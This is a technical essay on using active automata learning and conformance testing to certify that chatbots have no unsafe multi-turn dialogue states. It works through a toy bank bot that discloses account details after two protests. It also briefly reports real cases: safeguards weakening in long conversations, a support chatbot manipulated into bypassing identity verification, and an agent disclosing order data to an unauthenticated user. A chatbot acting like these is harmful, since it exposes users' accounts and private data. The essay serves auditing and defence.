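# Active automata learning for auditing chatbots: can an inferred state model certify coverage of unsafe dialogue states?

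## What is a dialogue state, and what would it mean to cover the unsafe ones?

Active automata learning is a family of methods for inferring how a system behaves from the outside. A program sends the system chosen sequences of inputs, records the outputs, and uses them to build a state model, which is a diagram of the situations the system can be in and how each input moves it from one to another. The computer scientist Dana Angluin published the best-known algorithm, L*, in 1987, and engineers have since used its descendants to find flaws in a bank-card reader and in internet security software. Chatbots are a newer and more difficult target. A company that deploys one would like to know whether any conversation can lead it to break a safety rule, and an outside auditor would like to vouch for the answer. Whether a learned state model can support such a statement depends on what a "state"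 of a conversation is and what the auditor means by "covering" the unsafe ones.

### What an outside auditor can do

The auditor works with a black box. In *Mining Workflow Graphs for Black-Box Boundary Testing of Conversational LLM Agents* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the tester can only reset the agent to a fresh session or send one message and read the visible reply. The tester cannot see prompts, tool calls, logs or databases. The system under test is the whole deployed chatbot, meaning the language model together with its hidden instructions, tools, memory and filters. Changing any of these parts can change the chatbot's behaviour, so a good score for the language model alone does not carry over to the chatbot.

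The easiest audit is to reset the chatbot, send one risky message, read the reply, and repeat with a few thousand other messages. This tests the chatbot only at the start of a conversation. Later replies depend on what came before, and some faults, which Lin and colleagues call state-dependent, appear only in those replies. They describe an airline agent that asks for confirmation of a cancellation only after it has looked up the booking and found it eligible. A tester who wants to know whether the agent would cancel a booking it has just refused to cancel must first get it to refuse, which takes more than an opening message.

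OpenAI acknowledged failures of this kind in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), which says that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. In the company's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that goes against its safeguards. A tester who sends only the first message would miss this failure.

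Outside testers saw much the same a few months later. For Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* (2025), its researchers and Stanford psychiatrists tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with isolated prompts and with long conversations in which symptoms emerged gradually. The chatbots often replied appropriately to the isolated prompts, but in the long conversations their safeguards weakened and they missed warning signs. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) similarly found that safe behaviour by open-weight models at the first turn did not reliably predict safe behaviour later.

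OpenAI has since worked on the problem. Its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports improvements in long conversations of 50% for suicide and self-harm cases and 16% for harm to others, measured on the company's own set of difficult cases. It gives no starting rates, so we can't tell from these figures how often the failure still occurs.

The same update complicates the reset, because ChatGPT can now carry short safety notes from one conversation into a later one. A new chat on an old account may therefore not begin where the previous one began. Common Sense Media's autumn 2026 audit, *ChatGPT for Teens*, raises a similar doubt. Its testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts, each linked to a parent's, and no parent received an alert. The four alerts that did arrive concerned accounts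 on which the testers had run hundreds of prompts over several weeks. Common Sense Media concluded that alerts depend on accumulated account history. OpenAI replied that accounts must stay linked for about three hours before alerts can work, and some of the new accounts had not met that condition, though others had. The evidence is suggestive, and an auditor would be wise to treat a new account, rather than a new chat, as the reset. Such an audit would, however, miss faults that appear only on old accounts.

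### A bank chatbot with three inputs

Suppose a bank deploys a chatbot and an auditor sorts customers' messages into three kinds. The letter *a* stands for a request for account details, *v* for passing the identity check, and *p* for a protest. Each letter covers many wordings. A component called the mapper turns the letter into an actual message and sorts the bot's reply into one of four classes: refuse, disclose, confirm or apologise. The bank's rule is "no disclosure before *v*", but the bot has a fault that makes it disclose account details in response to *a* after two protests, even without *v*.

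Such rules matter in real systems too. OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) records that attackers got Meta's support chatbot to reset passwords and bypass identity verification. According to Computing's *Meta AI flaw allowed hackers to seize Instagram accounts, company confirms*, the attackers reportedly just asked the assistant to replace the victim's email address with their own, and Meta has since fixed the flaw. If one request was enough, a single-message test could have caught the flaw. Such tests would never find the bank bot's fault, because the bot refuses every request that opens a conversation.

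If conversations were short, the auditor could try them all. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* announced in February 2023 that chat sessions would end after five turns, because very long ones could confuse the model, and that users would then start again from a cleared context. Under that cap, the bank bot's three inputs allow 3⁵ = 243 full-length conversations, which a script could run in an afternoon. At twenty turns there are about 3.5 billion. Even with only two branches at each message, Salmani and Lewis found complete enumeration practical only to a depth of eleven.

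A state model gets around this by grouping histories that make no difference to what follows. The usual form is a Mealy machine. It has a finite set of states *Q* with a starting state, a finite list of inputs *I* and a finite list of outputs *O*. One function, δ: *Q* × *I* → *Q*, gives the next state, and another, λ: *Q* × *I* → *O*, gives the output. So a state and an input together fix exactly one reply and one successor. Real chatbots reply with some randomness, which a Mealy machine cannot express, but the bank bot here is deterministic. Three states describe it completely:

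| State | *a* (ask for details) | *v* (pass the check) | *p* (protest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| locked (start) | refuse, stay locked | confirm, go to open | apologise, go to loosened |
| loosened | refuse, stay loosened | confirm, go to open | apologise, go to open |
| open | disclose, stay open | confirm, stay open | apologise, stay open |

"Locked" and "loosened" give the same reply to any single message, so distinguishing them takes two. After *p* and then *a*, a bot that started in "locked" refuses and a bot that started in "loosened" discloses. In general, two histories *u* and *w* lead to the same behavioural state when every continuation *z*, of any length, produces the same outputs after *u* as after *w*. A dialogue state in this sense is much coarser than a transcript, since thousands of different transcripts can lead to the same state.

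By this test, the histories *v* and *pp* lead to the same behavioural state, because no continuation separates them. After either one, the bot discloses on *a*, confirms on *v* and apologises on *p*, in any order and for as long as the conversation lasts. A learning algorithm is therefore right to merge them. The bank's database may well distinguish the verified customer from the one who complained twice, but if that difference never affects the replies, nobody can detect it through the chat window.

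This is a problem for the auditor, because nothing in the table marks the "open" state as dangerous. The bot is supposed to be in that state after a customer has passed the check, and disclosing account details there is its job. Whether the state is dangerous depends on how the conversation reached it, and merging discards that information.

### The monitor and the unsafe pair

A second, much smaller automaton, called a safety monitor, restores that information. It reads the inputs and outputs of a conversation and reports any breach of a stated rule. The idea goes back to Fred Schneider's security automata, and *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces rules of conduct on AI agents, also builds on them. The bank's monitor starts in "unverified" and moves to "verified" when it reads a successful *v*. If it reads a disclosure while still in "unverified", it moves to "violated" and stays there.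 The auditor could write this monitor from the bank's rule alone, without any information about this particular bot.

When the two automata run side by side on the same conversation, each point in the conversation has a pair of states, one from each automaton. Before any violation, the bank bot can reach four pairs: (locked, unverified), (loosened, unverified), (open, unverified) and (open, verified). An unsafe dialogue state is a pair from which the next input can cause a violation. Only (open, unverified) is unsafe. The shortest input sequence that reaches it is *pp*, and an *a* after that breaks the rule. The pair (open, verified) is safe even though it has the same model state.

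Tests of language-model agents have found the same confusion. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies rules about order, such as "authenticate before accessing data". In one test, a shopper asks a retail agent to return a camera. Although a guardrail was checking its output, the agent looked up the order at once and disclosed the details to a user it had never authenticated. The agent should look up orders for authenticated customers, so a check on single actions gives no reason to stop it. Without any guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both leading models of 2025, scored 77.4% and 83.7% for conformance to such rules.

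Kamath and colleagues raised both scores to 100% by checking each proposed tool call against the record of earlier calls before letting it run. A bank that can express its rule as such a check should probably use one, whatever an audit finds. An outside auditor still has work to do, because they can't install the check or see whether it works. A check on tool calls also may not stop a bot from repeating, in plain text, details already in its context.

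Some safety rules do not fit a small automaton. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for checking information, describes TemporalGuard, a tool that treats a conversation as a trace and checks rules about what must have happened earlier. That works for "no disclosure before *v*". But a limit on the rate of false alarms over a rolling window needs counting and arithmetic, and according to the survey, the basic logic of such rules supports neither.

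When replies are random, "leads to a violation" has to become "leads to a violation with a probability above a stated threshold", and someone must choose the threshold and the horizon. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitor for AI agents, looks beyond the next message to estimate the probability that a run will remain safe, and raises an alert when that probability falls too low. Under a definition that looks ahead in this way, even (loosened, unverified) could count as unsafe, since one more protest and a request are enough to reach a violation.

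### Four things "covered" can mean

An auditor who claims full coverage of the bank bot could mean that testing visited every state of the learned model. Two tests of one message each are enough for this. Sending *p* reaches "loosened" and sending *v* reaches "open", but neither test includes a request for account details.

Even testing every transition can miss the fault. The conversations *apap*, *vavp* and *pv*, ten messages in total, cover all nine transitions in the table. In *apap* the bot refuses twice, and the tester stops just as the bot reaches "open". In *vavp* it discloses, but after verification, as it should. None of the conversations shows a violation, though one more *a* at the end of the first would expose the fault. With the full table, the auditor could find the fault without further testing by listing the reachable pairs of model and monitor states. But that depends on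 the table being right. A learner that never tried a request after two protests might propose a model with only two states, "locked" and "open", in which protests change nothing. Tests covering every state and transition of that model could also pass. Both coverage percentages describe the learned model, and they apply to the chatbot only as far as the model is correct.

A claim of absence means that the chatbot itself has no unsafe state, provided that it belongs to a stated class, such as all deterministic machines with at most five states over the inputs *a*, *v* and *p*. A bot that gives in after ten protests instead of two needs eleven states, and the shortest conversation that exposes it has eleven messages. An auditor who assumed at most five states could carry out the audit correctly, issue the claim, and still miss the unsafe state.

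The remaining meaning is about frequency: unsafe conversations have at most a stated probability under a usage distribution, a declared distribution over the conversations users hold. Suppose each conversation has exactly three messages, each drawn independently. Only one of the 27 possible sequences, *ppa*, breaks the rule. The probability of a violation depends on the usage distribution, even though the bot stays the same. If the three inputs are equally likely, it is 1/27, or about 3.7%. If customers ask half the time, verify 40% of the time and protest 10% of the time, it is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5%. If someone has heard about the trick and sends *ppa* every time, it is 100%. A bound of this kind needs no state model, but it doesn't protect against people who depart from the distribution. Absence would cover those people too, as long as they keep to the listed inputs and the system is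 in the class.

### What "certify" adds

A certificate states a guarantee and the assumptions it depends on. If an auditor reports only that "we covered every state and found no violations", a reader cannot tell what would make the claim false. For a repaired bank bot, the auditor might instead certify that this version has no unsafe dialogue state under the rule "no disclosure before *v*" when it starts from a new account and receives only the auditor's wordings of *a*, *v* and *p*, provided that it is deterministic and has at most five states. The assumptions may be wrong, but the bank, a regulator or a rival auditor can see them and challenge each one.

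Some of the assumptions behind a certificate are in the tools used to classify replies. *Lumos* (2025), a framework for certifying language-model systems, includes specifications for multi-turn conversations in which the next question depends on whether the model complied with the last. The earlier work from which it takes its example used a search for stock refusal phrases to determine whether the model had complied, and a GPT-4o-based detector to determine whether the reply was safe. A guarantee obtained with these tools applies to replies as the tools classify them. In the bank's case, if the mapper labels a reply containing a partly masked account number as "refuse", the certificate will also count that reply as a refusal.

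## How does active automata learning build a state model?

An auditor doesn't start with a state table like the three-state one given above for the bank chatbot, and must infer it from conversations. Edward Moore posed this problem for finite deterministic machines in 1956 and proved that, with experiments alone, the effort can grow exponentially with the size of the machine. *Learning regular sets from queries and counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presented L*, an algorithm that can infer any such machine with only a polynomial number of questions, because a teacher supplies the information that experiments would be slow to find.

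### The learner and the teacher

In Angluin's setting, the teacher knows the machine, while the learner starts with only the list of inputs and can ask two kinds of query. In an output query, the learner submits an input sequence, and the teacher returns the outputs that the machine produces from its starting state. (Angluin's own version, the membership query, gets a yes or a no because it concerns machines that accept or reject words.) In an equivalence query, the learner submits a complete hypothesis, and the teacher either confirms that it behaves exactly like the machine or returns a counterexample, an input sequence on which the two give different outputs.

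An auditor can answer an output query by resetting the chatbot, sending it the input sequence and recording the replies. Isberner, Howar and Steffen (2014) list four conditions for this in *The TTT Algorithm*. The learner must know the inputs in advance, the replies must be observable, the system must behave deterministically under the chosen classification of outputs, and a reset must make each query independent of the one before. The bank bot meets all four. Equivalence queries are harder to answer because nobody in an audit knows the true machine, but we assume for now that somebody does.

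An active learner chooses its own inputs, so it can in principle reach behaviour that no customer has yet triggered. Passive learning, which infers a model from recorded conversations, is limited to the behaviour in those recordings. Ali, Sun and Zhao (2019) point out in *Model Learning*, a survey of the field, that a log with some behaviour missing leads to an erroneous model. If no customer of the bank has ever protested twice and then asked for account details, the bank's logs contain no trace of the fault. An active learner can send that sequence, though nothing described so far ensures that it will.

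### When two histories count as the same

L* builds on a theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957, thirty years before the algorithm appeared. As in the previous section, two histories belong to the same class, or dialogue state, when no continuation distinguishes them. A finite machine can reproduce the behaviour if and only if there are finitely many classes. The smallest such machine has exactly one state per class and is unique apart from the names of its states.

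The bank bot's infinitely many possible histories fall into three classes, one for each of its states. A bot that gave in as soon as protests outnumbered requests would instead have to keep a running count with no upper limit, and every value of the count would be a new class.

The theorem does not yet give a procedure, because proving that two histories are the same would require testing infinitely many continuations, although a single continuation can prove that they differ. L* therefore works with a finite list of continuations. It treats two histories as the same until a continuation on the list separates them, and it extends the list when the list turns out to be too short. Vaandrager (2021) writes in the conference tutorial *Active Automata Learning* that L* "approximates the Nerode congruence by means of refinement".

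### The observation table

L* stores its results in an observation table, with a row for each history and a column for each continuation (suffix). The entry for history *s* and suffix *e* holds the replies to *e* when the tester sends it immediately after *s*. The version for Mealy machines starts with one column for each input.

The upper rows hold the histories that the learner currently uses to represent states, beginning with the empty history. The lower rows hold every one-input extension of these histories that is not already an upper row. The learner needs the lower rows to find out where each transition leads.

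A table must meet two conditions before the learner can turn it into a model:

- It is closed if every lower row is identical to some upper row. If one is not, a transition leads to a state that the learner has not yet listed, so L* moves that row to the upper part and adds its extensions below.
- It is consistent if any two identical upper rows still have identical rows after the same further input. If they do not, one supposed state would have two different successors. L* then adds a column made of that input followed by the suffix on which the successors differ.

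The learner builds the hypothesis directly from a table that meets both conditions. Each distinct upper row becomes a state, and the row of the empty history is the starting state. The single-input columns give the outputs. To find where input *i* leads from history *s*, the learner finds the upper row identical to the row for *si*.

Angluin proved that a hypothesis built this way agrees with every entry in the table, and that any other machine that does so either behaves identically or has more states. L* therefore always proposes the smallest machine consistent with the replies so far. This can mislead a safety audit, because when a bot has not yet misbehaved, the smallest machine that fits its replies is often one that cannot misbehave.

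### L* on the bank chatbot

L* begins with the empty history in the upper part and *a*, *v* and *p* in the lower part. Nine conversations of two messages fill these four rows, since every conversation also includes the reply to its first message. The rows for *a* and *p* match the starting row, but the row for *v* differs because after the identity check the bot discloses account details instead of refusing. The table is therefore not closed, so L* moves *v* to the upper part and adds *va*, *vv* and *vp* to the lower part. Nine conversations of three messages fill the new rows, and all three rows match the row for *v*.

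| Part | History | *a* | *v* | *p* | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | refuse | confirm | apologise | |
| upper | *v* | disclose | confirm | apologise | |
| lower | *a* | refuse | confirm | apologise | (empty) |
| lower | *p* | refuse | confirm | apologise | (empty) |
| lower | *va* | disclose | confirm | apologise | *v* |
| lower | *vv* | disclose | confirm | apologise | *v* |
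| lower | *vp* | disclose | confirm | apologise | *v* |

The table is now closed, and it is consistent because no two upper rows are alike. The hypothesis has two states, which an auditor might call "unverified" and "verified". In the unverified state, the bot refuses requests, and neither requests nor protests change the state. Passing the check moves the bot to the verified state, where it stays from then on and discloses details on request.

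The safety monitor from the previous section has states with the same two names. Under this hypothesis, the monitor and the model always change state together, so they can reach only the pairs (unverified, unverified) and (verified, verified). No input leads from either pair to a violation, so an auditor who stopped here would report that the bot obeys the rule "no disclosure before *v*".

The hypothesis agrees with all 18 conversations but is wrong about a case they don't cover. They include two protests in a row and a request after one protest, but not a request after two. The teacher, who knows the machine, returns the counterexample *ppa*, for which the hypothesis predicts apologise, apologise, refuse, but the bot actually replies apologise, apologise, disclose.

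The learner must now find which of its merged histories caused the wrong prediction. One method, from Shahbaz and Groz's *Inferring Mealy Machines* (2009), removes the longest beginning of the counterexample that already has a row in the table, here *p*. The rest, *pa*, becomes a new column. Its ending, *a*, would also become a column, but the table already has it. The new column separates *p* and the empty history, which had looked the same.

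Filling the new column takes four more conversations. The row for *p* then matches neither upper row, so L* moves it up and adds three extensions below. Filling those takes eight more conversations. In the finished table, *pa* labels both a column, as a continuation, and a row, as a history.

| Part | History | *a* | *v* | *p* | *pa* | Same as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| upper | (empty) | refuse | confirm | apologise | apologise, refuse | |
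| upper | *v* | disclose | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | |
| upper | *p* | refuse | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | |
| lower | *a* | refuse | confirm | apologise | apologise, refuse | (empty) |
| lower | *va* | disclose | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | *v* |
| lower | *vv* | disclose | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | *v* |
| lower | *vp* | disclose | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | *v* |
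| lower | *pa* | refuse | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | *p* |
| lower | *pv* | disclose | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | *v* |
| lower | *pp* | disclose | confirm | apologise | apologise, disclose | *v* |

The three upper rows are the states "locked", "open" and "loosened", and the transitions match the bot's true table. The run took 31 conversations and 90 messages, including the counterexample.

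In this example the counterexample was already a violation, so the auditor knew about the fault before the model was complete. The finished model also shows that a request between the two protests makes no difference, so *papa* breaks the rule too. It also shows that no sequence with fewer than two protests breaks the rule, which a list of failed tests could not show.

Angluin's original method instead adds every beginning of the counterexample (*p*, *pp* and *ppa*) to the upper part of the table. The empty history and *p* then have identical rows, but adding one more protest to each leads to rows that differ in column *a*. This makes the table inconsistent, and the method fixes it by adding the same new column, *pa*. It produces the same model, but from a table with 16 rows instead of 10.

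### How many questions a run needs

The bank bot needed only one counterexample because the first table missed only one of its states. In general, each counterexample exposes at least one wrong merger and so adds at least one state to the model. Within a run, the learner keeps its earlier results and extends the table, though an update to the chatbot may make those results invalid.

A hypothesis never has more states than the minimal true model. If L* treats two rows as different states, they differ in some column, so the bot replied differently after those two histories and the true machine must be in different states after them. If the minimal true model has *n* states, L* needs at most *n* − 1 counterexamples to complete the hypothesis. For an auditor, the number of states found is only a lower bound. The first table proves that the bank bot has at least two behavioural states, but no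 table of this kind can prove that it has no more.

The number of output queries depends on *n*, on the number of inputs *k*, and on the length *m* of the longest counterexample. With Angluin's original method and yes-or-no answers, it grows like *kmn*² in the worst case. The factor *m* can raise the number of queries unnecessarily, because a counterexample found by chance can be hundreds of messages long, and most of those messages may be irrelevant.

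Ronald Rivest and Robert Schapire largely removed that factor in 1993. In their method, the learner replaces a beginning of the counterexample with the upper history that the hypothesis treats as equivalent, and checks whether the last reply changes. In *ppa*, the hypothesis treats the first *p* as equivalent to the empty history. Dropping it leaves *pa*, and the last reply changes from "disclose" to "refuse". Merging the two histories was therefore wrong, and the suffix *pa* distinguishes them. In a long counterexample, a binary search finds such a suffix in about log *m* queries.

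The worst case then becomes O(*kn*² + *n* log *m*). The first term comes from the model's *kn* transitions, since the learner may have to compare the state each one leads to with up to *n* known states. The second comes from analysing the counterexamples. Vaandrager, Garhewal and colleagues (2021), in *A New Approach for Active Automata Learning Based on Apartness*, prove this bound for their algorithm, L#, and note that it equals the best known for any algorithm of this type.

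For a chatbot with 20 abstract inputs and 50 states, *kn*² is 50,000, and counterexamples of 100 messages would add only a few hundred queries. Learning may take fewer queries in practice. On models of bank cards and of the network protocols SSH, TCP and TLS, with up to 66 states, L# needed only between *kn* and 4*kn* queries. If that range held for the chatbot, learning would take 1,000 to 4,000 conversations, which an auditor could easily run. But network protocols are far more regular than chatbots, and neither estimate includes the queries needed to find the counterexamples.

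### What TTT and L# improve

The observation table wastes queries because the learner must fill in each new column for every row, including rows it could already tell apart. Michael Kearns and Umesh Vazirani replaced the table with a discrimination tree in 1994. Each branching point of the tree holds a suffix, each branch is a possible reply, and each leaf is a state. To identify the state after some history, the learner starts at the top and follows the branch that matches each reply until it reaches a leaf, testing only the suffixes on that path.

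For the bank bot, the suffix at the top would be *a*. If the bot discloses, it was in "open" and the learner needs no further test. If it refuses, the learner resets, repeats the history and sends *pa*, which separates "loosened" from "locked". Identifying the state after each of the nine transitions takes 12 such tests, compared with 36 entries in the observation table for the same nine histories.

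TTT, the algorithm of Isberner and colleagues, uses such a tree and also shortens the suffixes in it. Their example is a file that a program can open, read and close. The program can write to the file only if it has switched the access mode to read/write, which it can do only while the file is closed. A long record of opening, reading and closing may contain one such switch and, much later, a successful write. Most earlier algorithms would store a large part of this record and repeat it in later queries. TTT ends up with the same data as if it had processed only the three steps that matter: switch, open and write. An auditor whose counterexample is a customer's 200-message complaint would benefit, because each irrelevant message in a stored suffix adds a call to the chatbot every time the learner uses that suffix.

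L# replaces the table and the discrimination tree with one observation tree that holds all conversations, in which those with the same beginning share a path. Two points in this tree are "apart" if the learner has tried the same continuation from both and received different replies, and that continuation is called a witness. In the bank's case, *a* is a witness that the empty history and *v* are apart, and *pa* is a witness that the empty history and *p* are apart.

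L# keeps a basis of points that are all apart from one another, and a frontier of points one input beyond the basis. If a frontier point is apart from every basis point, it is a new state and joins the basis. If two or more basis points are still possible matches, L# tries a witness that separates two of them from the frontier point. The replies must differ from those of at least one of the two, so each such query rules out at least one candidate. The hypothesis is ready when each frontier point has only one possible match.

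For Vaandrager and colleagues, apartness is a proven difference, while a match means only that no difference has been found. In the bank's first hypothesis, the learner matched *p* with the empty history without proof that the two were the same. It did so because a request had ruled out *v* and nothing had yet ruled out the empty history.

*Active Automata Learning with Adaptive Distinguishing Sequences* (Frohme, 2019) describes the ADT algorithm, which, like L#, can also choose each message based on the last reply. This saves resets. A request does not change the bank bot's state, so the learner can send *a* and, if the bot refuses, continue in the same conversation with *p* and *a*. One conversation can therefore identify any of the three states, and nine conversations cover the nine transitions. Saving resets would matter more for a real chatbot, where a clean reset may require a new account.

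Some older algorithms need no reset. According to Frohme, they often require that every state be reachable from every other. The bank bot fails this condition because no message returns it from "open" to "locked".

### Everything depends on the equivalence query

Auditors do not have to program the learning algorithms, because the open-source library LearnLib contains L*, TTT, L# and several newer ones. They supply only the inputs and a connection to the system. *LearnLib* (Frohme, Howar and Steffen, 2025) describes a two-phase loop. The learner explores until it has a stable hypothesis, and then an "equivalence oracle" searches for a counterexample. The loop ends when the oracle finds none. This would prove the model correct if the oracle were Angluin's teacher, but the search of a real system can miss a counterexample, so the final model may still be wrong.

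A better search can narrow this gap but not close it. Frohme explains that a true equivalence query is in general impossible for a black box because the problem is undecidable. No matter how many conversations the auditor has tried, there is always a larger machine that gives the same replies to all of them but a different reply to the next one.

The polynomial bounds leave out the work the teacher does. A bot might disclose details only if the conversation opens with one particular series of 20 messages, each a request or a protest, and otherwise behave perfectly. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, such series, and a wrong guess gives no hint of the right one. Angluin's teacher would supply the series in a single answer, and the learner could do the rest with relatively few queries. An auditor without a teacher might have to try most of the million. Moore identified this exponential work,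 and L* moves it into the equivalence query without removing it.

Experience with real systems supports this. When Vaandrager and colleagues counted only the messages sent by the learners, the algorithms differed visibly, and the table-based method with Rivest and Schapire's improvement did worst. When they also counted the messages sent to test the hypotheses, all the algorithms performed similarly, probably because testing dominated the total. They also cite a study of 202 software components at ASML, which makes machines for chip production. The study obtained models for 134 components within a time limit, and one of its main conclusions was that testing the hypotheses is the bottleneck. Choosing L# over L* would thus save an auditor some conversations, but would do little to reduce the testing needed to check whether the model is right.

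Faults like the bank's are especially easy to miss because the input that causes them has no immediate effect. Isberner and colleagues likewise note that switching their file's access mode changes nothing visible until the program opens the file and tries to write. The switch may therefore be missing from a first hypothesis, and if writing is rare, the omission can go unnoticed for a long time.

An auditor can use prior knowledge to guide the search. LearnLib can run several oracles in sequence, and Frohme and colleagues use this to check a prepared set of critical runs before any systematic tests. For a chatbot, these runs could be conversations that have broken similar bots. Conformance testing comes next. It derives tests from the hypothesis itself and can fully replace the teacher only under an assumption about the number of states. Without a test that happened to include *ppa*, L* would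 have stopped at the two-state model, which was closed and consistent, matched every reply the bot had given, and satisfied the bank's rule.

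## What can the learned model guarantee when the system is finite and deterministic?

L* is only as reliable as the search for counterexamples that replaces Angluin's teacher. Without that search, L* would have accepted the bank bot's two-state hypothesis, which satisfies the rule "no disclosure before *v*", and missed the disclosure after two protests and a request (*ppa*). An auditor without a teacher can test the hypothesis against every machine up to a chosen size, test it on random conversations, or check the safety rule on each hypothesis and replay any predicted violation on the bot. These methods support different claims about the bot. This section assumes that the bot is finite and deterministic, because random replies need other methods.

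### Testing up to a chosen number of states

A larger machine can always pass a finite set of tests and still differ from the hypothesis, so a tester has to declare in advance which systems to consider. Vaandrager and Melse (2024), in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines*, call this set of systems the fault domain. It usually consists of all machines with at most *m* states. A test suite is *m*-complete if it detects every machine in that domain that behaves differently from the hypothesis.

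M. P. Vasilevskii in 1973 and T. S. Chow in 1978 independently found a way to build such suites, now known as the W-method. As Kocsis, Koenders and colleagues (2026) explain in *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata*, each test joins three pieces end to end:

- An access sequence leads to one state of the hypothesis. The bank bot's two-state hypothesis needs the empty sequence and *v*.
- A middle part follows, which can be any series of at most *k* + 1 inputs. Here *k* is the number of extra states the tester allows for, so a hypothesis with *n* states gives *m* = *n* + *k*.
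- A separating suffix comes last. The suffixes together must distinguish any two states of the hypothesis, and for the bank bot *a* alone does so.

With *m* = 2, the tester allows for no extra states, so the middle part has at most one message. Removing tests that are the beginning of longer ones leaves five conversations: *aa*, *pa*, *vaa*, *vva* and *vpa*. The bot passes all five, so the tester does not find the fault.

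The learner had already held all five conversations while filling its table. A test suite that allows for no extra states adds little because, by Angluin's proof, the finished table already rules out every other model with the same number of states. An auditor gets a stronger guarantee only if the suite allows for at least one extra state.

With *m* = 3, the middle part has up to two messages and the suite grows to 15 conversations. One of them, *ppa*, is a counterexample because the hypothesis predicts a refusal but the bot discloses.

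To see why the suite is complete, suppose a bot has at most *n* + *k* states and passes every test. After the *n* access sequences, it replies differently to the separating suffixes, so it must have been in *n* different states. At most *k* states remain, and until all are found, at least one is a single message away from a state already reached, so *k* more messages are enough to reach them all. The "+ 1" is one further message, which tests every transition out of every state.

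The suffixes then identify where each transition leads. Every state of the bot responds to them exactly as one state of the hypothesis does, which makes the two states a matching pair. From such a pair, every input produces the same reply and leads to another matching pair. The bot and the hypothesis therefore agree on conversations of any length, even though the tests are short, which ordinary testing cannot guarantee.

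The test suite grows quickly as the guarantee gets stronger. For the two-state hypothesis, the table gives the size of each suite and the largest number of protests a bot can take before giving in if the suite is still to catch it.

| States allowed (*m*) | Conversations in the suite | Catches a bot that gives in after at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 1 protest |
| 3 | 15 | 2 protests |
| 5 | 135 | 4 protests |
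| 11 | 98,415 | 10 protests |
| 21 | 5.8 billion | 20 protests |

If the bank repaired its bot so that the two-state hypothesis became correct, 135 conversations of at most six messages would be enough to certify the hypothesis, provided the bot is deterministic and has at most five states. A script could run them in about an hour.

### The price of the bound, and where it comes from

A hypothesis with *n* states has *n* access sequences and may need almost as many separating suffixes. With |*I*| inputs and *k* extra states, the worst case is therefore about *n*² × |*I*|^(*k*+1) tests. For 20 states, 10 inputs and 3 extra states, this is 400 × 10,000, or 4 million conversations. Running them one after another, at ten seconds each, would take about 15 months. A fourth extra state would multiply the number of tests by ten.

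The upper bound *m* on the number of states must come from outside the tests, such as from design documents or experience with similar bots, because learning gives only a lower bound. Vaandrager and Melse doubt that a black-box tester can usually justify a small upper bound, because each yes-or-no variable added to a program can double its number of states. For example, if a developer adds a flag to a 20-state chatbot to record whether the customer has mentioned a lawyer, the bot may then have 40 states. A test suite that allows for those 20 extra states has about 4 × 10²³ tests.

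Prior knowledge can make a test suite smaller. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, study systems in which every output after an error is also an error, as would be the case for a chatbot that closes a session and then only repeats "this session has ended". They prove that the tester can cut each test at the first error without losing completeness, provided that both the system and the hypothesis have this property. With a reliable list of sequences that must lead to errors, the tester can drop more tests. In their toy version of an internet security protocol, the suite shrinks from seven tests to one.

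This helps only if the assumption is true. If a bot says the session has ended but resumes when the user protests, the shortened test suite stops just before the fault. An auditor who uses the shortcut should list it in the certificate, next to *m*.

### Limiting distance instead of size

In 1964, F. C. Hennie called for tests that would remain practical when a fault adds many states. Vaandrager and Melse respond by limiting how far away the extra states may be rather than how many there are. Their fault domain includes every machine in which each state can be reached by an access sequence followed by at most *k* inputs. It also includes machines in which two access sequences lead to equivalent states, which the separating suffixes expose anyway. They call a test suite that is complete for this domain *k*-*A*-complete, where *A* is the set of access sequences.

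The W-method's suites already meet this standard, so the same tests give a broader guarantee. Vaandrager and Melse give the example of a learned model of the FreeBSD operating system's TCP server, which has 55 states and 13 inputs. With *k* = 2, the old guarantee covers machines with up to 57 states. The new one covers machines with up to 9,309 states, as long as every state is within two inputs of one reached by the model's access sequences (the inputs used to reach each state of the learned model). For the chatbot with 20 states and 10 inputs, their formula raises the limit at *k* = 3 from 23 states to 20,111.

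Testing for the lawyer flag also becomes manageable. If mentioning a lawyer sets the flag and changes nothing else, each of the 20 new states is one message away from a known state, so *k* = 1 is enough. The worst case then falls from 4 × 10²³ tests to 40,000.

The distance bound helps much less with a bot that counts protests. If the bot gives in after ten, one of its states is nine protests from the start, so the tester still needs *k* = 9 and the same 98,415 conversations. An auditor who relies on the bound is in effect claiming that no hidden state requires a long, specific build-up. That is doubtful for chatbots, because OpenAI and outside testers have found safeguards that weaken only as a conversation gets longer.

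Some newer methods produce smaller *m*-complete suites but lose the broader guarantee. For a two-state turnstile, one of these methods, SPYH, needs only five tests to catch every faulty version with up to three states. Vaandrager and Melse constructed a faulty turnstile with five states, each at most one input away from a known state, that passes all five tests. The W-method's larger suite for one extra state would catch it, which gives the auditor a reason to use that suite.

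How often real faults lie within such a short distance is still an open question, and Vaandrager and Melse call for experiments to settle it. They cite one encouraging study, in which Felix Hübner and colleagues planted faults in software for a train speed monitor and an airbag controller. Test suites from the W-method and a close relative found clearly more of these faults than random testing did, even when the faulty program was outside the fault domain and the certificate would not have covered it.

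### Drawing conversations at random

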